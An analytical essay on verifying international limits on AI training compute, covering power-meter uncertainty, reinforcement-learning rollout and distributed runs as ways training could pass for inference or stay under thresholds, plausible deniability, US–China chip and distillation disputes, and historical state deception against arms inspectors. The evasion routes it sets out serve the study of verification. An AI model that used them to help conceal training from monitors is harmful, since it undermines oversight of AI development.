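The data centre's power draw is P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is the power that goes to everything else. The value of r varies with the type of number the chip is processing, the values of those numbers and the chip's voltage. Halving r allows twice as many operations per second for the same P and P₀. Because a meter measures only P, the verifier cannot calculate a single value of F from the reading.

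Kimpson and colleagues express the uncertainty as the largest amount of hidden work that a power record cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full capacity. On Nvidia A100 chips, the theoretical ceiling was 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. They also found a way of running the chips that hid at least 0.41. When they gave the verifier the most additional access, including the ability to rerun the declared work, the ceiling fell to 0.059.

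These fractions matter near a threshold. At full capacity, 10,000 H100s could perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. If the A100 results carried over, a share of 0.41 would allow about 3.5 × 10^25 hidden operations, enough for a run above a threshold of 3 × 10^25. A share of 0.059 would allow about 5 × 10^24, a sixth of the threshold. These figures include operations that would not be useful for training, so the real gap may be smaller, but a power meter alone is still a poor way to count FLOP.

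### Reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, which mixes training and inference. The model first generates answers to a set of problems, a stage called rollout. A program or another model scores them. The developer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and repeats the cycle. During rollout the weights do not change, so the chips are doing inference even though the purpose is to train the model.

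Rollout takes up most of the time. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that one task spent 71% of its time on rollout, 7% on scoring and 22% on updating the weights. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) puts rollout at 70–80% of the total time in typical tasks, and *BatchGen* (2026) at 60–80%. According to *SortedRL* (2026), rollout can use 70% of computing resources when the model's answers run to 16,000 tokens. These papers are about making rollout faster, so they may concentrate on cases where it is slow, but their figures agree fairly well.

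Most of these shares measure time. Rollout probably accounts for a smaller share of operations than of time, because chips often wait during rollout for data from memory or for the last few long answers to finish.

Reinforcement learning makes the traffic test less reliable because gradients move only during the update. Some developers put rollout and updates on separate groups of chips, and a monitor that checked only the rollout group would see what looked like inference. Others use the same chips for both, and the system in *CTRL* (2026) runs the two at the same time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name reinforcement learning as a possible weakness of limits on network traffic but did not test this.

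The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that rollout and serving customers often use the same software, but that in rollout the trainer holds a whole batch of problems and can choose their order. Customer requests arrive from outside, at times the operator does not control. A monitor with access to the network might notice that a cluster's requests all came from inside the company. This would not prove that the cluster was running rollouts, because companies also run large batches of permitted inference, for example to process documents or test a finished model.

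Reinforcement learning also complicates the threshold. Suppose the earlier hundred-day run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP was reinforcement learning with *RollPacker*'s breakdown, and that the chips worked at the same rate throughout. If the agreement counted only the operations that update the weights, it would miss most of the run's computation. The total would come to about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below a threshold of 3 × 10^25. If the agreement also counted rollout, the run would exceed the threshold, but the total would be much harder to check because the monitor would have to separate rollout from ordinary inference.

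### A run divided among several sites

Developers used to need one large cluster for frontier training because the copies of a model exchanged gradients at every step. Low-communication methods relax this requirement. In DiLoCo, the best known, each site trains its own copy for many steps before averaging its changes with those of the other sites. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin made the exchanges 500 steps apart, total traffic between their two machines fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Traffic during the exchanges still reached 150–200 megabytes a second, compared with about 10 kilobytes a second for inference. A monitor with reliable data from inside a site could therefore still tell that the site was training a model.

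Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training runs spread over many small sites with ordinary internet connections. At 10^25 FLOP, dividing the run made it about three times as expensive. At 10^26 FLOP, the hardware would cost about $3.8 billion, and the model would be only as good as one trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster. These results suggest that a low threshold is much easier to avoid this way than a high one, though they extrapolate from smaller experiments, and better methods could lower the cost.

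A few large sites could also share a single run. Rahman cites other researchers' design for a run across 23 large data centres, with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre and a total power draw of 10 gigawatts. Satellites could find all of the data centres, but their images would not show that the sites were working on the same model.

Rahman warns that even when a monitor finds one of the sites, it may be unable to prove that the site belongs to a larger run. Each firm could produce an accurate record of training below the threshold and say that its work was unrelated to the others'. Simultaneous bursts of traffic at several sites would be good evidence of a connection, but the monitor would need data from all of them. Daley's two-party agreement would give it no right to records from a third country.

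Scher and Thiergart think that monitors may have to cover even relatively small data centres, such as one with 5,000 chips, which could contribute to a larger training run. This would extend monitoring to many more firms with no interest in frontier training.

### Overall assessments

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that splitting up a training run loses little efficiency and that intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. But they expect little from unilateral monitoring, and their forecast depends on states agreeing to install verification equipment in data centres.

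Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from published research and 18 expert interviews. They describe six largely independent layers of evidence, three based on chips or attached devices and three on people. They believe that any one of these could verify compliance if governments fully developed it, though many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. This judgement about what engineers can achieve is more optimistic than existing tests justify.

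In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected monitors to have difficulty classifying a state's computing from power use and similar measures. The 2026 tests suggest this was somewhat too pessimistic for single chips and small clusters. But none took place in a working frontier data centre, and the adversaries were researchers with limited time and equipment, not governments.

### Researchers

Much less has been published on what researchers' behaviour reveals. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements and find that only two include monitoring where researchers work. Nobody appears to have measured likelihood ratios for this kind of evidence, but the same reasoning applies.

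A sudden increase in hiring is only weak evidence of prohibited training, since a growing inference business needs many of the same engineers. A publication can show that a group has mastered a useful method, but the method often also has an ordinary purpose. Low-communication training, for example, lets a company combine data centres when no single power grid can power all its chips.

Silence is also hard to interpret, because AI companies already keep many of their methods secret from competitors. A sudden change would be more informative. If a group that published regularly stopped, and its leading members all moved to an unnamed project, an analyst would have reason to look more closely, although the group might just be working on a new product.

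Researchers are more useful as witnesses because they may know the purpose of a run, which a power meter cannot measure. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes (which protect or reward insiders who report violations) to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the result depends on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who helped American regulators obtain a $415 million settlement from the bank Merrill Lynch in 2016 and received $83 million in awards. The government in that case wanted to hear from them, but a government that was breaking an agreement would try to stop its researchers from talking to foreign inspectors.

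A state could also restrict knowledge of a prohibited training run to a small group. An engineer who maintains the cluster might then truthfully tell an inspector that he knows of no prohibited training, because nobody has told him what the chips are computing.

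## Plausible deniability

A government that tells its engineers nothing about a prohibited training run can cite their honest statements in its defence. It keeps plausible deniability until someone is both able and willing to disprove that defence.

Deniability differs from secrecy, in which no outsider has seen the act, and from ambiguity, which is a property of the evidence. A case in *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) shows the difference. In the 1970s South Africa dug two shafts in the Kalahari Desert for nuclear tests and claimed to be drilling for water. Soviet satellites photographed the site in July 1977, which ended the secrecy. American analysts concluded that the site's only possible military purpose was nuclear testing, so the evidence was hardly ambiguous. South Africa still kept its deniability, because President Jimmy Carter cared more about preventing a test than about getting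 a confession. He wrote on a memo, "If they have to lie about what their plans were, let them do so."

A state accused of an undeclared training run could respond in three ways. It could deny that the run took place. It could say that a private firm carried out the run without the state's knowledge. Or it could admit the computation but claim that it was allowed, for example because the chips were only doing inference.

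Each response takes different evidence to rebut. Proof that the run happened refutes a denial, but the state can then blame a firm, and the accuser needs to show what officials knew or ordered. Whether the run was permitted depends on both what the agreement covers and what the chips did. Negotiators can address some of these problems in advance by making each state responsible for all runs on its territory and by defining precisely which computation the agreement covers.

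### Returning to compliance without a confession

Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, argues that deniability can also help to enforce a rule. A state under pressure to give up a secret programme may see little reason to comply if it expects inspectors to find proof of old violations and new punishment to follow. An accuser can reduce this fear by showing what it already knows, so that a concession reveals nothing new. It can also accept an innocent account of the past in return for good conduct in future. Dual-use technology makes such an account easier to give, because the state can claim it always intended the equipment for peaceful use.

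The Kalahari episode shows that such a bargain can fail. As Pauly recounts in his chapter on South Africa, *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, the foreign minister, Pik Botha, denied everything and demanded evidence, and the Americans showed him photographs. South Africa called off a planned test and pledged that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives, that the site was not for testing them, and that it would not test any. Carter announced the pledges on 23 August. South Africa's leaders had no intention of keeping them and moved the programme underground. They completed a first device by the end of 1979 and eventually built six weapons. Pauly's main explanation is that they expected punishment over apartheid whatever they did about the bomb.

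Pauly's better example is South Africa's nuclear disarmament. In November 1989 President F. W. de Klerk approved a plan to dismantle the weapons, destroy some of the records and admit to enriching uranium to weapons grade, but not to making bombs. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Officials feared that a full confession would make the country look like another Iraq, where inspectors were then confronting Saddam Hussein's government over its weapons programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the declared uranium without asking what it had been for. Waldo Stumpf, who had headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, recalled, "They never asked us, so we never had to lie." De Klerk disclosed the arsenal in March 1993 and claimed that the treaty had not obliged him to do so earlier.

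Deniability made this disarmament easier but probably did not cause it. Pauly himself attributes the decision mainly to the approaching end of apartheid, since the white government did not want to leave the weapons to a Black-majority government.

South Africa's secrecy also made later verification harder. The IAEA could not confirm the dismantling until South Africa admitted that it had built weapons, and by then the country had destroyed some of the evidence. The agency did not establish until 2010 that no significant quantity of nuclear material was missing. Much of that delay arose because South Africa had estimated the uranium in its waste drums without measuring each one, which a confession in 1991 would not have changed. The destroyed records are the clearer warning for an AI agreement. If a state deleted its training logs to protect an innocent explanation of its work, inspectors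 might never learn which models it had trained, and copies of a model are much easier to hide than uranium.

In *Caught Red-Handed*, Pauly and Nutt (2021) argue that how a state uses proof of a violation depends on its leverage over the violator. A state with leverage can keep the proof private and blackmail the violator by threatening to publish it, which still allows the violator to save face. A state with less leverage is more likely to share its proof with others, and it publishes if it does not trust them to act. The Soviet Union did both in 1977, sending its findings to Washington on 6 August and announcing through its news agency two days later that South Africa was planning a nuclear test.

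### Enforcers that hide a violation

An enforcer may also stay silent when it has no hope of changing the violator's conduct. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, give two reasons. News of a violation can make other states think that fewer states follow the rule, so that breaking it seems less shameful. The news can also alert them to a threat and lead them to arm in response.

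Their model has an enforcer, a potential violator and a bystander. The potential violator decides whether to break the rule, and only the enforcer sees what it does. If there is a violation, the enforcer learns how severely it could punish the violator, then publishes or conceals the proof. If the enforcer publishes, the violator can return to compliance and escape punishment, or continue and be punished. Finally, the bystander decides whether to break the rule too. The enforcer wants as many states as possible to comply, and is slightly worse off if it conceals a violation.

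The enforcer publishes if that will bring the violator back into compliance, or if the bystander's choice does not depend on the news. It conceals the violation if the violator will not give way and the bystander will comply only if it hears nothing. But the bystander knows that enforcers sometimes conceal violations. After hearing nothing, it complies only if

p(Ω − b) + (1 − p)(1 − q)(Ω − b − d) > 0

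In this formula, p is the probability that the other state had too little to gain from a violation, and q is the probability that the enforcer would have enough leverage to reverse one. Ω is the value the bystander places on complying, b is what it would gain from having the weapons, and d is the extra security the weapons would give it if the other state had them too. The first term covers the case where there was no violation, and the second covers a violation that the enforcer could not reverse and therefore hid.

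For example, suppose Ω = 3, b = 2, d = 4 and q = 0.5. If p = 0.8, the total is 0.5 and the bystander complies. If p = 0.5, the total is −0.25 and the bystander arms despite the silence. Concealment therefore works only when states already trust each other a good deal.

Carnegie and Carson tested the model on 13 secret nuclear programmes, using declassified American documents to establish what officials expected and whether they shared what they knew.

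| | Violator likely to comply | Violator unlikely to comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk that others follow** | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: Argentina, Brazil |
| **High risk that others follow** | Publicised: North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea, Iraq after 1990 | Concealed: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

All 13 cases fit the prediction, and in some of the documents officials state the reasoning. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of Israel's programme in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". American officials expected Brazil to resist pressure as well, but they saw its relations with Argentina as an intermittent rivalry and did not hide what they knew.

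The test is weaker than the score suggests. To show that fear of imitation drives concealment, Carnegie and Carson need to compare the seven states in the right-hand column. Only Argentina's and Brazil's programmes were publicised, and they describe these two cases as closely linked. They also accept that other motives could explain the silence about Pakistan. South Africa is a difficult case because the Soviet Union had already made the accusation public and Carter responded to it at a press conference.

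The United States tried to limit nuclear programs even when they remained concealed. *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) finds that the United States tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from getting the bomb and, when that failed, tried to prevent further steps such as testing.

In an AI agreement between two rivals, the state that detects a breach is also the state the breach threatens, so the model would apply mainly to what that state tells other countries. The model would matter more in the wider agreement that Daley thinks necessary. If the United States found a prohibited run that it could not stop, it might say nothing for fear that other members would begin their own. Members who understood this would find American silence less reassuring. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less discretion, such as an international organisation,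 might help. A secretariat could be such a monitor if it had to report its findings to every member.

### When several parties could be responsible

Sometimes the accuser knows that a violation took place but not who committed it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models this problem for cyberattacks. One of several potential attackers may get a chance to strike. The defender then receives an imperfect signal of whether there was an attack and who made it, and decides whether to retaliate. The defender can perceive an attack that never happened, miss a real one or blame the wrong party.

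The defender gains y from retaliating against a guilty suspect, but only y − 1 if the suspect is innocent. If β is the probability of guilt, the defender's expected gain from retaliating is βy + (1 − β)(y − 1), which simplifies to y − (1 − β). It therefore retaliates only if y is greater than 1 − β, the probability that the suspect is innocent.

Suppose the evidence points equally to two states and both are equally likely to attack. Each has a 50% chance of being innocent, so a defender with y above 0.5 retaliates against either one. If one state becomes three times as likely to attack as the other, the chance that the other is innocent rises to 75%, and the defender retaliates against it only if y is above 0.75. The less suspect state can now attack at lower risk. In equilibrium, when one state becomes more aggressive, all of them attack more often.

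Baliga and colleagues cite the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics as an example. American authorities say Russian military intelligence carried it out through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a natural suspect because of its earlier attack on Sony Pictures.

Better attribution usually strengthens deterrence, but it can also weaken it. A defender might retaliate only when it is more than 70% sure of guilt, and a warning sign might make it 80% sure. Suppose a new forensic method then divides these warnings into two equal groups, one in which guilt is certain and one in which it is 60% likely. The defender no longer retaliates in the second group, so three in eight of the guilty parties it would have punished now escape. Committing to a policy in advance can reduce this problem, though the best policy does not always mean more retaliation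 after every signal. The advance agreement on breaches in Daley's treaty is such a commitment.

The sheltering effect requires at least two plausible culprits. A treaty monitor might face that situation if it found an undeclared run in a data centre that rented chips to customers from several countries. Suspicion would fall on the country with the worst record, making the others somewhat less likely to be blamed. Unlike the defender in the model, the monitor could ask for records or a visit before accusing anyone.

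### Smuggled chips

Three disputes between the United States and China in 2026 show how governments and companies respond to accusations about AI. They concern American export controls and commercial rights, which China has never agreed to enforce, so none involves a treaty breach.

American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping to send servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries financial news, puts the servers' value at $2.5 billion. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and Nvidia said it had strict compliance procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

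MEXC also describes invoices that Bloomberg found in filings with Chinese government agencies. They record sales by the Chinese company Sharetronic to one of its own subsidiaries. Sharetronic replied that its equipment came from "legal and compliant channels" but did not directly answer questions about the invoices. It thus claimed that it was allowed to have the equipment and did not dispute having it.

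There is less public evidence for the accusation against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to LatestLY, American officials said in February that it had trained its latest models on restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips, reportedly at a site in Inner Mongolia. Outsiders have to trust the government making such a statement, whereas they can at least try to check an invoice.

### Remote access and Kimi K3

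The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as Chiacu reported for Reuters. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot has not responded and that China's government has rejected the allegations.

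Even if the chips were in Thailand, their use would still be in question. Kratsios said only that Moonshot had "likely" used them for training. The Next Web relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. Both accounts could be true, because a company can train one model in one place and use chips elsewhere for other work. Alibaba denied supplying H200s, the type of chip Bloomberg's sources named, but did not deny the deal. The type matters because export rules are stricter for some chips than for others.

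Moonshot's legal position would also depend on how it obtained the computing power. American lawmakers called renting chips abroad a loophole in the controls, and a bill to restrict it was pending in Congress when The Straits Times reviewed the dispute. A company that had only rented chips before the rules changed could therefore admit the training and still claim it was allowed, which would be harder for a company that had bought restricted servers through an intermediary.

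### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. The technique is common and often legitimate, but American officials and companies object to its large-scale use without permission. In February, Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, according to *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). In July, Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 and had switched between methods of access to avoid detection.

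The public evidence consists mainly of Anthropic's counts and Kratsios's statement that the government had information. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its figures without its account records. Hamit reports that some experts doubted whether Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, since the two models came out so close together.

China denied the alleged distillation and also claimed that distillation was permissible. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the spokesperson said that the accusations lacked evidence, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that large American multinationals considered the technique widespread. These positions are compatible, and together they require the accuser to prove both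 that the distillation took place and that it was improper.

The ministry did not blame the companies, and had little need to, because Washington had accused them rather than the Chinese state. Under a treaty, the accusation would also be aimed at the government, which might then prefer to say that a company had acted alone.

The Straits Times notes that a compromise on distillation would require the two countries to agree on what counts as improper and how to gather evidence of it. Without such an agreement, a Chinese company could admit to every exchange Anthropic counted and still claim it had broken no rule its own government accepts.

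## Denial and deception in practice

In the disputes over chips and distillation, the innocent explanations came after the accusations. A state that plans a violation can prepare its explanation in advance and arrange what outsiders see to match it.

*Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) defines denial as an attempt to block information that would let an opponent learn the truth, and deception as an effort to make the opponent believe something false. States usually combine the two, because a false story will not last if the truth is easy to find. The Soviet armed forces used one word, *maskirovka*, for both. According to *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002), the main aim of *maskirovka* is to hide an operation by misleading the adversary about its nature, scope and timing, and the term covers everything from strategic planning to the camouflage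 of troops.

### Raising doubt and creating false certainty

Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, distinguish two kinds of deception by their effect on the target. Ambiguity-increasing deception gives the target more plausible possibilities to consider, so it delays its decision or spreads its forces thinly. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies feigned invasion threats at points from Scandinavia to the eastern Mediterranean, which helped keep German troops in Norway and the Balkans. Misleading deception reduces doubt by making one wrong explanation attractive. In 1941 Germany presented its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain. Stalin expected an ultimatum before any attack, and the deception left him certain of a mistaken view of Germany's intentions.

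Misleading deception can become ambiguity-increasing deception if the target resists the false story but cannot settle on the true one. The distinction is still in use, and the Federation of American Scientists quotes a US Army manual that adopts it.

Ambiguity-increasing deception pushes the likelihood ratio of an observation towards 1, so the observation gives a treaty monitor little evidence either way. Misleading deception makes the monitor believe the ratio is well below 1, so it treats a trace of the violation as evidence of compliance. In war, misleading the enemy usually gains more than confusing it, since a confused enemy can still defend several places. A treaty violator may only need to create doubt, because the violation can continue if the monitor accuses nobody until it is fairly sure.

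Daniel and colleagues distinguish three aims of deception: shaping the target's beliefs, influencing its actions, and benefiting from those actions. They argue that success should be judged by the third. By that test, a state could hide a training run from monitors and still fail, for example if its rival assumed the worst and started a run of its own.

### A record made of deceptions that came to light

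Much of what scholars know about deception comes from Barton Whaley, who catalogued historical cases of deception and surprise, mainly in war. Godson and Wirtz report that 83% of the 230 deception campaigns he surveyed succeeded. That figure is hard to interpret because historians do not learn of or record every case, so they could arrive at a similar figure whether the true success rate was 90% or 50%. If 90 of 100 deceptions succeed, and historians find out about all ten failures but only half of the successes, they will record a success rate of 82%. If only 50 succeed, but historians record all of those and just ten of the 50 failures because failed schemes interest them less, the recorded rate will be 83%.

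The bias is worse in arms control, because there may never be a battle to reveal a successful deception. Everard, in *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration*, quotes the American reconnaissance expert Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden".

The four cases below were all exposed, and in each the government responsible later collapsed, which made its records and officials easier to reach. These cases can show how deceptions work and how some fail, but not how often monitors catch them.

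| Case | What the state hid | Cover | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German air force | Pilots, aircraft and airfields | Airline, flying school, mail and advertising | About 16 years | Inspectors suspected it by the 1920s; Hitler announced it in 1935 |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | Missiles, warheads and most of the troops | Farm aid; an Arctic exercise | Five weeks after the first missiles landed | Aerial photographs |
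| Soviet biological weapons | Weapons research and production | Civilian biotechnology; contaminated meat | About 15 years after Biopreparat began | Defectors |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | The purpose of the radar | Tracking spacecraft | About four years until discovery, six more until the admission | Satellite images, then a change of Soviet policy |

### German air power under Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 severely restricted German armaments, and the Allies sent an Inter-Allied Control Commission to check compliance. Its officers carried out more than 800 inspections in six weeks of autumn 1924. *Long Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018) explains that they achieved little because staff at many sites knew they were coming, and because the Army Peace Commission, a liaison office in the German Defence Ministry, obstructed them at every opportunity. German officials had been surprised that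 the Allies allowed such an office.

Germany did its most sensitive work where the inspectors could not go. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, was eager to cooperate with Soviet Russia, which War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* describes as the only other European state as hostile to the post-war order. Under secret agreements of 1922, the two countries set up a centre at Lipetsk in Russia to test aircraft and train pilots. German officers nominally left the army while they trained there, and their aircraft arrived disguised as mail planes.

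To staff the programme, the ministry placed 120 former military pilots in the state airline, Lufthansa, or in "advertising squadrons" that officially did skywriting. Godson and Wirtz describe these squadrons as the first operational units of the new air force. Officials paid for the programme by inflating the sums for parts and labour in the public budget and diverting the difference.

The Allies also made the cover more convincing by relaxing their rules. Germany argued that it should be allowed aircraft for mail, advertising and sport, and the Allies agreed. In 1926 they let it build high-performance aircraft for air shows and speed records, and those designs became the basis for the military aircraft it tested at Lipetsk. Negotiators on AI would hear similar requests, perhaps to exempt large training runs for medicine or weather forecasting. Each exemption might be reasonable but would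 also give a violator another innocent explanation.

The inspectors saw through the deception. One of them, the British naval officer Fanshawe, told his German counterpart at the end that "not one word you uttered was true". The commission, which the Allies withdrew in January 1927, stated in its final report that Germany had never intended to disarm. But it had no proof of a systematic violation, and London and Paris took no action. According to Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Gordon cites, Britain's estimates of German air strength in the 1930s were low because higher ones would have called for a response that officials did not want to make. If she is right, the cover stories worked partly because they gave the Allies a reason to do nothing.

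After Hitler announced the air force in March 1935, Germany began to exaggerate its strength. Officials repainted transport aircraft to look like bombers and flew them in mass displays, and within months British estimates went from too low to too high. Gordon judges that German air power was never as limited as the governments of the 1920s claimed or as strong as Hitler boasted. His account and the one by Godson and Wirtz both draw heavily on Whaley, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

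Lipetsk is the part of the case that applies most directly to AI, because a state can use chips in a country outside the agreement far more easily than Germany could move pilots and aircraft to Russia.

### Soviet missiles in Cuba

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided in the spring of 1962 to place nuclear missiles in Cuba. At first only five officers of the General Staff planned the operation. They wrote the plans by hand, and from May to October couriers carried every message about the deployment, because the planners did not trust even coded signals. Ships' captains learned their destination from sealed envelopes they opened in the Atlantic.

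The planners prepared different stories for different audiences. They named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the Soviet far north, told the troops they were going somewhere cold, and issued many units with skis and fleece-lined parkas. The story for foreigners was farm aid. Tractors and harvesters stood on the top decks, with military equipment below or behind false superstructure. Missile and other military specialists travelled as irrigation experts and machine operators. Hansen thinks these covers would have failed under questioning, since the men knew nothing about the jobs and had to pick up the basics from the few real specialists travelling with them.

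The Soviet and Cuban governments also passed accurate information about the deployment to Cuban émigré groups that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) did not trust. Cuban intelligence had held back about 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops and missiles, and in late September it let them go through to Miami. The CIA was already receiving many false or absurd reports from Cuba, and it dismissed the accurate ones too. Hansen's evidence that this tactic was highly effective comes from a former Cuban intelligence officer, who had some reason to take credit for it.

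The first medium-range missiles reached Cuba on 8 September. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, according to Unto the Breach. Technical manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, helped analysts recognise what the photographs showed. The sites were hard to conceal once construction had begun. One Soviet politician had claimed the missiles would blend in with the palm trees, but General Anatoli Gribkov of the General Staff thought only someone with no military experience could believe that.

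American intelligence agencies count the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba as a success. War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* calls it more of a near-failure, because the missiles had been on the island for five weeks before they were found. By late October, the Soviet Union also had about 41,900 personnel there, four times the American estimate.

Of the four cases, this one is closest to an AI training run in its timing. Khrushchev planned to reveal the deployment himself in November, so the deception had to last only a few months, about as long as the hundred-day run in the earlier example. But a missile site has only one purpose, so the farm-aid story failed once analysts had identified the sites in photographs. An equally clear photograph of a data centre would not disprove the claim that it was running inference rather than training.

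### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially belonged to the civilian microbiology industry. Biopreparat made vaccines and other medical products, but it also developed biological weapons, in parallel with the Defence Ministry's own laboratories, and told many of its scientists that the work was defensive. According to Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, it employed tens of thousands of people.

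In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals with a military microbiology facility. American officials suspected that spores had escaped from the facility, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. This was a good cover story because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, people can catch it from infected meat, and animals near the city had died of it. Soviet doctors presented the explanation to American scientists as late as 1988, and some of the Americans found it plausible.

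The security police had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists kept tissue samples and notes that contradicted the official account by showing that victims had inhaled the spores. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues visited the city and mapped where the victims had been. Their results, published in 1994, showed that most had been in a narrow band running downwind from the military facility, and that livestock had died further along the same line. By then, President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged that the military was responsible.

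Even a correct explanation in 1979 would have exposed only the Defence Ministry's facility. Western governments learned about Biopreparat ten years later from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Washington and London then pressed the Soviet leadership in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The Soviet hosts restricted what the visitors saw and insisted the work was defensive, but the visitors left unconvinced. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in more detail. Historians question some of his more dramatic claims but do not dispute that the programme existed and was very large.

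Biopreparat is the best precedent for disguised work at a declared AI site. Its civilian work was real and shared people and equipment with the weapons work, and inspectors could not establish from a visit what the laboratories were for. However, inspectors of an AI site might have a trustworthy record of what every chip had computed, and inspectors of a biological laboratory had nothing equivalent.

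### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory and facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior might help direct a missile defence. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. American satellites found it in 1983.

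The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was too large to hide. Moscow did not deny that it existed, but said it would track spacecraft, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty permitted. American officials answered that it looked like a known early-warning radar at Pechora and was poorly oriented for tracking satellites. The Soviet government let members of the US Congress inspect the site in 1987, but the radar was unfinished and the visit did not end the argument. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been a violation all along. Soviet participants have since explained that the site was cheaper than one in the far north, which suggests that the leadership wanted to save money on early warning, not prepare a secret missile defence.

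During the dispute, the two governments made little use of the Standing Consultative Commission, which they had created for such questions. Everard finds that the Reagan administration played down the commission's role and that press allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion even harder. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* argues more generally that technical progress in monitoring is permanent, while political progress can reverse almost overnight. Satellites detected the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, but the Soviet government admitted the violation only when its policy changed.

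A large AI data centre would probably lead to a similar argument, except that the state would claim it was for inference rather than space tracking. The radar's physical features, such as the direction it faced, gave evidence of its purpose, but a data centre has few such features. Delay would also help a violator more, because a state could finish a hundred-day training run before the two sides had arranged a visit, whereas the radar never came into service during six years of argument.

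### Cover stories and the observer's expectations

German and Soviet planners relied on civilian cover, and the covers that lasted longest were real businesses. Lufthansa carried passengers and Biopreparat made vaccines, whereas the Soviet personnel who posed as irrigation experts in Cuba had no expertise in irrigation. An AI company with millions of customers would have even better cover because it would not need to invent anything.

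Secrecy may matter less than plausibility. Daniel and colleagues observe that almost every large deception leaks some information, but many succeed anyway because the target explains the leaks away. They cite a survey of ten cases in which an adversary obtained unusually valuable intelligence, five of them genuine and five planted. The recipients believed all the planted intelligence and dismissed four of the genuine pieces as too good to be true. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits what happened to the letters from Cuba.

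Expectations also shaped how observers read good evidence. In September 1962, American intelligence analysts judged in a formal estimate that Moscow was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba, because it had not taken such a risk before. In his chapter on psychology in the report by Daniel and colleagues, Richards Heuer argues that people tend to keep their first hypothesis even after being warned of deception. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception, a Cognitive Process Approach* concludes that better collection and greater alertness are often not enough, and recommends a dedicated staff to look for deception. That staff would also have to guard against the opposite mistake, because analysts who expect cheating can just as easily explain away evidence of innocence, as happened with Iraq's weapons programmes.

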